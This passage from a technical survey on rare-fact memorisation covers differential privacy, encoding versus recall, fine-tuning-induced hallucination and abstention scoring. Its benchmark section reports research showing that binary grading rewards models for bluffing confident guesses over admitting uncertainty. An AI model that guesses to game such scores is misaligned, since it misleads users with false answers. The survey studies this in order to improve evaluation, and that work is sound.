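Repetition loosens the limit in the same way. If the birthday appears in m protected sequences, we can remove them one at a time, and each removal adds another factor of e^ε. Leaving out the tiny terms in δ, the limit becomes

P(right) ≤ e^(mε)/365.

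The table compares this with goldfish loss, again treating the date as a single token:

| Where the birthday appears | Chance that goldfish loss always omits the date (k = 4) | Highest accuracy the privacy formula allows (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One obituary | 25% | 2% |
| Two identical copies | 25% | 15% |
| Two differently worded texts | 6% | 15% |
| Three identical copies | 25% | 100% |
| Three differently worded texts | 2% | 100% |

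Hans and colleagues think goldfish loss may have an advantage in how it treats copies. Copies matter for VaultGemma because its developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and its privacy guarantee counts each copy as a separate example. The 2% limit would therefore not apply to an obituary they sampled three times.

The formula gives only an upper limit on correct answers, and private training can do much worse. A private model could stay within that limit without giving any wrong answers by replying "I don't know" to every question about a birthday. But a base model that keeps writing about these people will get nearly all their birthdays wrong.

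### Facts in a privately pretrained model

Sinha and colleagues looked for recitation by giving VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and comparing the next 50 with the original. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. The cost shows in the benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
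|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA (social situations) | 49.3% | 46.2% | not given |
| ARC-Easy | 71.3% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | 61.0% | 39.1% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA | 39.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma kept 73% of the ordinary model's score on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, but only 28% on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce a fact. Allowing for lucky guesses, it still kept about 58% on ARC-Easy. TriviaQA questions are mostly about things that many documents mention, so we expect the loss to be greater for obscure facts.

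In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined whether private models leave out what they failed to learn or write something false instead. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the text. A second language model split each result into short claims and checked them against the real article. The FactScore is the percentage of claims the article supports.

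| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did worse than every ordinary Gemma model in all three groups, and its result on science articles was particularly poor. Those articles first appeared on Wikipedia after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them, while GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and could not have. Yet the two models' average scores were almost the same.

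None of the ordinary models exactly matches VaultGemma. Gemma 2 2B used the same training data mixture but has twice as many parameters, and Gemma 3 1B is about the same size but used a different mixture. Because the gap is consistent, privacy likely caused much of it, but the comparison can't show exactly how much. Also, an unsupported claim may be true but missing from the article.

### Private fine-tuning

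Ramesh and colleagues had more control when they fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training data ends in 2020. They used about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were not in GPT-J's original training data. These are the FactScores for the new articles:

| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
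| Fine-tuned without the new articles | 30.3 | 52.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private fine-tuning led to lower scores than ordinary fine-tuning, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the tests for the AI articles at ε = 16. The private models scored slightly higher than a model fine-tuned without the new articles (second row), so they may have learned a little from those articles, but they missed most of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

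Private fine-tuning did not seem to harm facts learned in pretraining. On 250 articles that GPT-J had seen before, private and ordinary fine-tuning did not differ significantly. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen, and this may have helped. A developer could therefore add private data to a model without much risk to the rare facts it already holds, though the original training data would have no privacy protection.

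Five computer science students also checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. In the half with higher FactScores, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's (ε = 16). They often disagreed with the automatic checker about individual claims, so the exact FactScores are uncertain, but the ordinary model scored higher with both methods.

The private models repeated some of their errors. Both described AlphaEvolve, a Google system for designing algorithms, as a shooter video game. The ordinary model repeatedly described it as a tool for generating molecular structures, which is also wrong but is still software for science. Getting the same answer several times is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the fact.

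### Flatter predictions

Private fine-tuning also made the models less certain about the next token in the new articles, and stricter privacy budgets increased this uncertainty. Ramesh and colleagues measured it with the effective vocabulary size, which is the exponential of the entropy and equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. If a model treats all 365 dates as equally likely, the size is 365. If it gives the right date a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates, the size is about 38.

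A flat distribution does harm only when the model picks an answer, and always picking the most likely token may not solve this. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, also flattens its predictions but keeps the tokens ranked in the same order. In the private models, the ranking changed on the new articles, so a wrong token could rank above the right one. On text from pretraining, the ranking stayed much the same, which fits the finding that older facts survived.

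The researchers also demonstrated the effect in a bigram model. Of 25,000 possible statements about who ate what and where, 2,000 were true, and the researchers drew 200 training statements from those. The model hallucinated more as they added more privacy noise to its counts, because the noise can move probability from observed facts to combinations absent from the training data. Miao and Kearns, by contrast, reduced hallucination by repeating true examples.

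### How much repetition a private model needs

In their last experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch (one pass through the data), and training lasted 15 epochs. They counted facts of a given frequency as learned if the model assigned the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

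Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. With a privacy budget of 30, it needed 60 repetitions per epoch. With a budget of 13 or 6, it learned nothing, even though the most frequent facts appeared 900 times in total.

The paper gives the threshold for the pretrained model with a budget of 1,311 as 30 repetitions per epoch in one place and 7 in another. The lower figure seems more likely, because the paper also describes a large gap between this model and one that started from random weights, which needed 30.

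These thresholds probably don't carry over to large training runs. The dataset had only 580 sentences per epoch, so a fact that appeared 60 times made up about a tenth of it. Each batch had about 64 examples, whose clipped gradients can have a combined length of at most about 64C. With a privacy budget of 13, σ is 0.7, so the noise in one step would have a length of about 6,500C in the smallest GPT-2, with about 85 million weights left to train. VaultGemma's batches are so large that its gradients can add up to 518,000C, far more than the noise of about 19,000C.

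The experiment also doesn't test facts that appear only once, since even the rarest appeared 15 times during training. But it shows that private training can fail long before the theoretical limit requires it to, because with a budget of 13, the formula would allow perfect recall of a fact that appeared in a single example.

Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether post-training could teach private models to express uncertainty or abstain. They expect this could reduce the tradeoff but would not remove the risk of hallucination, since ordinary models still hallucinate after such training.

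## Facts that are stored but not recalled after post-training

If a model gets Maren Holt's birthday wrong, it may have no record of the date, or it may have stored the date but failed to recall it for that particular question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) describes the first case as an empty shelf and the second as a lost key. In the paper's example, the question is "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model can fail to answer "Oasis" and still name the club when asked where Oasis first played, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing.

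Learning a missing fact requires more training data or a larger model, but post-training or a better prompt may be enough to bring out a stored one.

### Measuring encoding and recall

Calderon and colleagues say that a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one where the fact appeared in training. The model knows the fact if it can also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. They define recall as access to an encoded fact.

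Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. An automated pipeline selected facts that are hard to guess and don't change over time, then wrote ten questions about each:

- Two questions test encoding. The model receives the article's text up to the answer, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.
- Four questions test recall without the text. Two ask for the answer directly and two ask in reverse, as in the Oasis example.
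- Four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions, which test recognition.

The researchers collected eight responses to each question and graded the question as

g = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses),

leaving out refusals and partly correct responses. A model passes a question if g is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and knows the fact if it passes all four recall questions. The encoding questions allow no reasoning, because a model might otherwise work out an answer it hadn't stored. For recall, the researchers tested each model both with and without reasoning, meaning text that a model writes for itself before it answers.

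### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% (26–34% in the paper's more detailed results). With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11–12%.

Small models are more likely than large ones to lack a fact altogether. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version, as we would expect from the capacity limits described earlier. Recall failures made up a larger share of errors as Gemma model size increased.

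For rare facts, recall is the main problem in the larger models. The researchers used visits to a Wikipedia page as a measure of how well known its facts are. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Least visited fifth of pages | Most visited fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
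| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

The model therefore lacked about 5% of the rare facts and stored another 35% that it couldn't recall without reasoning. In other frontier models of the time, the recall gap often exceeded 25 points.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps a model reach stored facts rather than derive new ones. Prompting the Gemma models to think step by step worked less well. It made them more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently.

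Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning helps a model answer simple questions that it otherwise almost never gets right. However, if the model invents a fact while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared four reasoning models' answers with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that the models don't reason about their own knowledge as well as they could. They also found that reinforcement learning can teach models to access stored facts better.

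### How reliable the measure is

The pass rules exaggerate the difference between encoding and recall. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. Suppose a model passes any question about a popular fact 97% of the time and any question about a rare one 90% of the time, independently of the other questions. It would count as encoding 99.9% of the popular facts and 99% of the rare ones, but as knowing only 89% and 66%. The 7-point difference per question between popular and rare facts would appear as an encoding gap of 1 point and a recall gap of 23.

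In practice, a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, so the distortion is smaller, but it isn't negligible. If we count only direct questions, the kind people would ask about a birthday, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. Calderon and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with stricter and looser values for the 0.5 threshold, but this doesn't test the one-of-two and four-of-four rules.

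The source text can also give a model clues. An article about a Scottish band narrows down who its bassist could be, so a correct completion may be partly a guess. This matters less for birthdays, since nothing else in an obituary reveals the day.

The largest uncertainty is whether the results apply beyond Wikipedia. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training data, and other websites copy it, so even a fact from a rarely visited page may appear many times. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their facts are relatively prominent. The 94.5% for rare facts is therefore weak evidence about facts that appear only once, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary.

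Studies of less widely covered facts suggest that models really do lack many of them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models had to produce each fact, and also accept the true version and reject an altered one. They could do both for widely covered recent events. For lottery numbers, which few people write about after the draw, they didn't fully manage both for any year.

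Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 identifiers from a medical vocabulary, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The model got 2.8% right. They then sampled 50 answers for each term. Their figures imply that at least one was correct for only about 8% of the terms, so this small model probably had no usable record of most of the identifiers.

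The model learned the identifiers that had appeared in the samples after an average of 2.9 passes through the fine-tuning data, compared with 11.4 for the others. Fast relearning may therefore be another sign that a model has partly stored a fact.

### Changing the name in a question

Whether a model recalls a fact can depend on which name the user gives. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built a dataset of 14,672 facts, where the questions about each fact differ only in the name used for the person or thing. They took the alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym Jack Back.

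All 13 models they tested were sometimes right under one name and wrong under another. Changes in spelling, accents or punctuation did little harm, whereas aliases and especially initials often changed the result. The official name wasn't always the best one. Pythia-12B got a footballer's sport wrong under his full name, José García Castro, but right under his nickname, Pepillo II. (Some of these reversals could be lucky guesses, since there are only so many common sports and occupations.)

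Accuracy rose with how often the particular name appeared in the training data, and with how often all the names for the same person or thing appeared in total. Models therefore seem to share some knowledge between names without fully connecting them.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. The two results are compatible because rewording a question usually leaves its names unchanged. If Holt's obituary uses her married name, a model that has stored the right date may still give a wrong one to a former pupil who asks about her under her maiden name.

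### Fine-tuning that disrupts recall

Post-training can make recall worse without removing the facts. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and then tested them on general knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of TriviaQA answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 65.03% to 43.95%, while multiple-choice scores on MMLU rose slightly. The researchers also tested the same TriviaQA facts in both closed-book and multiple-choice formats. Closed-book accuracy fell by about 19 points, and multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

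Much of this drop came from the format of the answers. The researchers examined 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. In 77.3% of them, the fine-tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong form. The medical training data paired each answer with an explanation, which may have taught the model to elaborate. Adding four examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

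That recovery is better evidence of storage than the multiple-choice scores, because recognition takes less information than recall. The model in the earlier example, which stores only a 5-bit fingerprint of each birthday, would choose the right date from four options more than 90% of the time. If asked to name the date, it would have about 12 matching candidates and be right only about 9% of the time. So a model that still recognizes a fact may have lost most of the information needed to state it.

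Recognition sometimes declined too. Scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 64.75 to 49.03 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 58.74 to 45.89 in the 3-billion-parameter version.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose Recall-Anchored Distillation (RAD). During medical training, the model also processes 10,000 general passages in the style of Wikipedia. For each token in the second part of a passage, the loss adds a penalty if the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. The method needs no questions or correct answers. The researchers compared it with replay, which trains on the same passages with the standard loss:

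| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | MMLU, non-medical | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 64.8% | 65.0% | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 59.4% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned with replay | 59.5% | 64.9% | 32.9% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned with RAD | 60.1% | 65.2% | 51.6% | 15.2% |

RAD recovered a little over a third of the loss on TriviaQA. Replay made recall worse, so the benefit came from copying the original model's probabilities, not from training on additional general text. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, RAD raised the TriviaQA score by less than half a point.

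### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

A related worry is that teaching a model facts it doesn't know will also teach it to make things up. Several researchers had suggested this before *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested it in a controlled experiment that became the starting point for later work on the subject. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets of questions and varied the share of unknown facts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts with different prompts.

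The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its test accuracy on other questions fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned unknown facts. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had answered reliably was 55.8%. With early stopping, usually after 5 to 10 passes, it was 95.6%, because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts. Removing the unknown facts from the training data also avoided most of the drop in accuracy.

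In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and looked for the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other familiar facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

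Learning new facts could make a model forget old ones for three reasons: it runs out of capacity, it learns to answer whether or not it knows, or the new facts interfere with similar old ones. One experiment tested these explanations by teaching models invented facts about either name-like words or random identifiers. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model could give the wrong location for Milan. Forgetting grew with the number of name-like words but was close to zero for random identifiers, even with a million new facts. This points to interference as the main cause, since the other two problems would cause forgetting in both cases.

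Their remedy resembles RAD. They first train the model for one pass on familiar facts to teach it the question format, and keep a frozen copy. They then add the new facts and penalize the model when its probabilities differ from the copy's. With this penalty, performance on familiar facts fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Updating only the attention layers also protected the familiar facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

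Constraints on the weights worked much less well. Accuracy on familiar facts ended at 78–84% with weight decay, LoRA or penalties for changing the weights, compared with 91% for the method that constrains the model's outputs. Most of the regularization methods discussed earlier also act on the weights, so they may not protect stored facts during post-training.

These experiments measured only whether a model gave the right answer, so they don't establish that the old facts were gone. Davidson and colleagues tested recall (stating a fact) separately from recognition (judging statements about it). They taught eight models 150 invented facts, then trained them on unrelated ones. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. Recognition had also appeared before recall when the models were first learning the facts. Some apparent forgetting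 may therefore be a failure to recall facts the model still stores, although the fingerprint example shows why recognition alone can't establish this.

### Learning from their own hallucinations

Reinforcement learning can also add false facts to a model. In a common form, the model writes several responses to a question, each with its reasoning, and is rewarded for those with the right final answer. Training then makes everything in the rewarded responses more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning.

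Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models retain these statements. They trained six open models on questions about TriviaQA facts or a collection of stories and articles, and found that 25–55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim. They turned some of these claims into multiple-choice questions and measured

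memorization score = average recall of the claim after the update − recall just before it.

The score averaged 4.83 percentage points for claims in rewarded responses, compared with 0.17 for similar claims that received no reward. Models memorized a claim about as strongly when they later retracted it in their reasoning. A model that writes "Holt was born in May. No, it was March" can therefore learn the wrong month even if its final answer is correct.

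The effect was strongest for hard questions, probably because of how the training method, GRPO, scales rewards. It compares each response with the others to the same question. If only one of eight responses is right, the standard formula gives it a weight of about 2.6. If seven are right, each gets about 0.4. Questions about obscure facts are likely to be hard, so training may most strongly reinforce false statements made while answering them.

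The multiple-choice test has limits. Atmakuru and Goyal note that a model that chooses a false claim from a list won't necessarily state it unprompted. The true answer also doesn't seem to have been among the options, since "None of the above" was correct in one version. (Models chose it 7 points less often after training had reinforced the false claim.) But models also became more likely to generate the false claims, and a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the effect only slightly.

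### Whether alignment suppresses rare details

Badhe and colleagues argue in their survey of the long tail that reinforcement learning from human feedback favours common knowledge, and that models learn to hedge, abstain or give generic replies that leave out rare details. They also write that heavy instruction tuning can make models less well calibrated on rare facts.

The survey gives no figures for this claim. It cites works including Kirk and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalization and Diversity* and Lin and colleagues' *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, which address wider questions. A model can give less varied answers, or do worse on some benchmarks, without recalling fewer rare facts. To support the claim, researchers would need to compare recall of common and rare facts in the same model before and after alignment.

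The closest measurement comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts fell to 7.4 points below its peak, but only 2.6 points below where it started. With their remedy, it ended 3.1 points above the start. They used supervised fine-tuning without human feedback and didn't report rare facts separately. Alignment may well suppress rare details, but this has not yet been established.

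### What to test after suppressing memorization

A closed-book score alone can't show whether a suppression method removed a fact or only made it harder to reach. For Holt's birthday, a developer could run four tests:

| Test | What the model receives | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The obituary up to the date | The weights contain the date |
| Recognition | The question and four dates | The model can rule out most wrong dates |
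| Recall | The question alone | A user would get the right date |
| Recall with reasoning | The question and room to reason | The model can reach the date with extra computation |

The encoding test needs a change before it is used to evaluate suppression methods, because it requires a model to continue a training text, which many of these methods are designed to prevent. A model might fail to complete the obituary but still answer the question, so the test could make a method look more destructive than it is. Placing the same fact in a newly written passage would reduce this problem.

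Each test also needs a baseline. With four options, guessing gives 25%, so a recognition score of 40% means the model recognizes only about 20% of the facts and guesses on the rest. The developer should train models with and without the suppression method, compare their scores on facts of known frequency, and grade answers by meaning so that a change in format doesn't count as a lost fact. Asking about the same subject under several names would show whether the method broke the fact's link to one name or to all of them.

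If recall falls but recall with reasoning stays the same, the fact is still in the weights and post-training may restore access to it. If all four scores fall to chance, the model has probably lost the fact, and only new training or an outside source can supply it. The weight deletion described earlier lowered closed-book scores much more than multiple-choice scores, which fits either explanation.

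## Calibration and the decision to answer or abstain

A model that has lost Maren Holt's birthday can reply "I don't know" instead of giving a false date. To do so at the right times, it needs good answer calibration and a rule for how much confidence is enough to answer, but it doesn't need generative calibration. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that aligned models should have poor generative calibration.

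### The answering rule

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t.

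| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

(The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

A model with no record of Holt's birthday has a confidence of 1/365 in any date, so if wrong answers are penalized by more than 1/364 of a point, guessing scores worse on average than abstaining. If the model has a partial record and gives the right date a probability of 30%, it should answer at a confidence threshold of t = 0.25 and abstain at t = 0.5.

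The same rule follows if a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns t points. Kalai and colleagues prefer this form because it is easier to explain. If "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

### A thousand questions about rare facts

In a hypothetical test, a developer asks two models 1,000 questions about rare facts and scores them at t = 0.75. The ordinary model knows 600 of the answers. The other, trained with a regularization method that suppresses memorization, knows 450.

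| | Ordinary model | Regularized model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 450 |
| Score if it guesses wrongly on the rest | 600 − 3 × 400 = −600 | 450 − 3 × 550 = −1,200 |
| Score with perfect abstention | 600 | 450 |

Perfect abstention removes every false answer from both models, but it doesn't restore the 150 facts that the regularized model lost. People who ask about those facts get "I don't know" where the ordinary model would have given the correct answer.

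A comparison could hide this if the developer taught only the regularized model to abstain. That model would score 450 against the ordinary model's −600, and suppression would seem to have eliminated hallucination, although the gain comes from abstaining, which the ordinary model could learn too. If both models guess on the same share of the questions they can't answer, the ordinary model always scores higher. Even with perfect abstention, the regularized model scores higher only if the ordinary model guesses wrongly on more than 50 of the 400 facts it doesn't know.

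### When confidence is imperfect

Real models can't tell exactly which answers they know. Suppose that each model answers 80% of the questions it knows and guesses wrongly on 10% of the questions it doesn't. The ordinary model then withholds 120 right answers and scores 480 − 3 × 40 = 360, while the regularized one scores 360 − 3 × 55 = 195.

The withheld facts are likely to be the more obscure ones, since a model's confidence tends to be lower on them. If the ordinary model answers 95% of the questions about the 300 better-known facts and 65% of those about the 300 rarest, it still answers 80% overall, but 105 of the 120 withheld facts are among the rarest 300.

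A suppression method can therefore reduce useful recall without erasing anything, by pushing the model's confidence in a rare fact below the threshold. Privacy noise could do this by flattening the model's predictions. If the regularized model answered 60% of the questions it could get right instead of 80%, users would receive 270 of its 450 right answers, and its score would fall from 195 to 105.

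A perfectly calibrated model can still make poor decisions about when to answer. If a model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions and reports 60% confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but at a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 it abstains on all of them and scores 0. To decide well, a model also needs to give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the model that always reports 60% and 1 for a model that gives every right answer more confidence than every wrong one.

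### Knowledge that GPT-4o withheld

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured how an option to abstain affects right and wrong answers. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, and gave each one four options, from which GPT-4o had to choose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The new prompt advised caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

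| | Without an option to abstain | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.7% | 30.0% |
| Wrong | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Abstained | not possible | 56.6% |

Abstaining removed about 34 right answers for every 23 wrong ones. Some of the 34 must have been lucky guesses, since there were only four options, but many were probably facts that GPT-4o had stored. Under the scoring rule above, abstaining on these questions improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.6. At a penalty of 3, the score per 100 questions rises from about −45 to −10, which is still worse than always abstaining.

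GPT-4o's confidence distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.90 after adjustment on a separate set of questions, but the model did not use that confidence well when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and found that the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, with abstention falling only gradually as confidence rose around that point. At 97% confidence, the curve still predicts that the model will abstain on about a quarter of the questions.

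Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty or the ease of retrieving relevant text from an outside source. Ease of retrieval was the study's closest measure of how common a fact is, and it didn't significantly improve the prediction once the analysis included confidence. This suggests that rarity affects abstention mainly by lowering confidence, though the study didn't count how often each fact appears in training data.

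A correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so the researchers also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations they could edit. They chose 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all answered correctly, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding this vector while the model processed 500 other questions raised its confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when the vector was subtracted most strongly and on 7.0% when it was added most strongly. About two-thirds of the effect came from confidence shifting between the real options and the option to abstain, and about a quarter came from a change in how the model turned confidence into a choice.

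Raising the model's confidence made it answer many more questions, with slightly lower accuracy. The share of its answers that were right fell from 59.2% at the lowest confidence to 53.7% at the highest. Per 100 questions, right answers rose from about 20 to 50 and wrong answers from about 14 to 43. A developer can reduce false answers by making a model less confident in general, but will lose right answers almost as fast.

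### What benchmarks reward

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which is the rule above with t = 0. A random guess at Holt's birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining never gives the best expected score under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, and argue that hallucination persists after post-training partly because developers select models by such scores.

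"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing false statements.

Results on SimpleQA show that accuracy alone can mislead. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate on it than GPT-5-mini, though more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

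They propose stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points. Graders have long penalized wrong answers, but usually without telling the model. When the prompt states the penalty, one model can do best at every confidence threshold by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining more often when the penalty is high. They want to add such rubrics to established benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

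A test of open rubrics on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions compared Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with versions of the same models that used a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, it improved the scores of all four models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (At a penalty of 0, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.) Without the safeguard, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but their scores were still negative at penalties of 3 and 9.

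This experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which system looks best, but not that benchmark scores caused the guessing. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) provide some support for that second claim in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained three small and medium-sized models with two different rewards. One gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The other penalized wrong answers according to a threshold in the prompt. When the final test penalized errors, the models trained with the penalty scored higher in all six comparisons. So a reward that scores abstentions and wrong answers the same produces models that guess too much, at least when developers train on it directly.

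### Objections to stated thresholds

No single penalty for wrong answers is right in every case. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Stating the confidence threshold in the prompt makes grading fair, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and anyone who combines results from several thresholds in a leaderboard has to decide how much weight to give each one.

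Grading replies only as right, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out some useful ones. If someone asks for a birthday, "sometime in autumn" may be true and helpful, but a strict grader would count it as wrong or as an abstention. A biography with one wrong date among twenty correct details is also hard to classify. Kalai and colleagues accept these limits but argue that an option to abstain is still better than none.

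A more practical problem is that the threshold has little effect on some models. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to abstain below a stated confidence, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. They wrote 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that made the model abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. A low score on an open rubric might therefore reflect the wording of the prompt as much as the quality of the model's confidence.

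Kalai and colleagues argue that the decision to answer or abstain still matters when a model can search the web, because ordinary grading rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing reliable, as it may for a schoolteacher's birthday.

### Training a model to report its confidence

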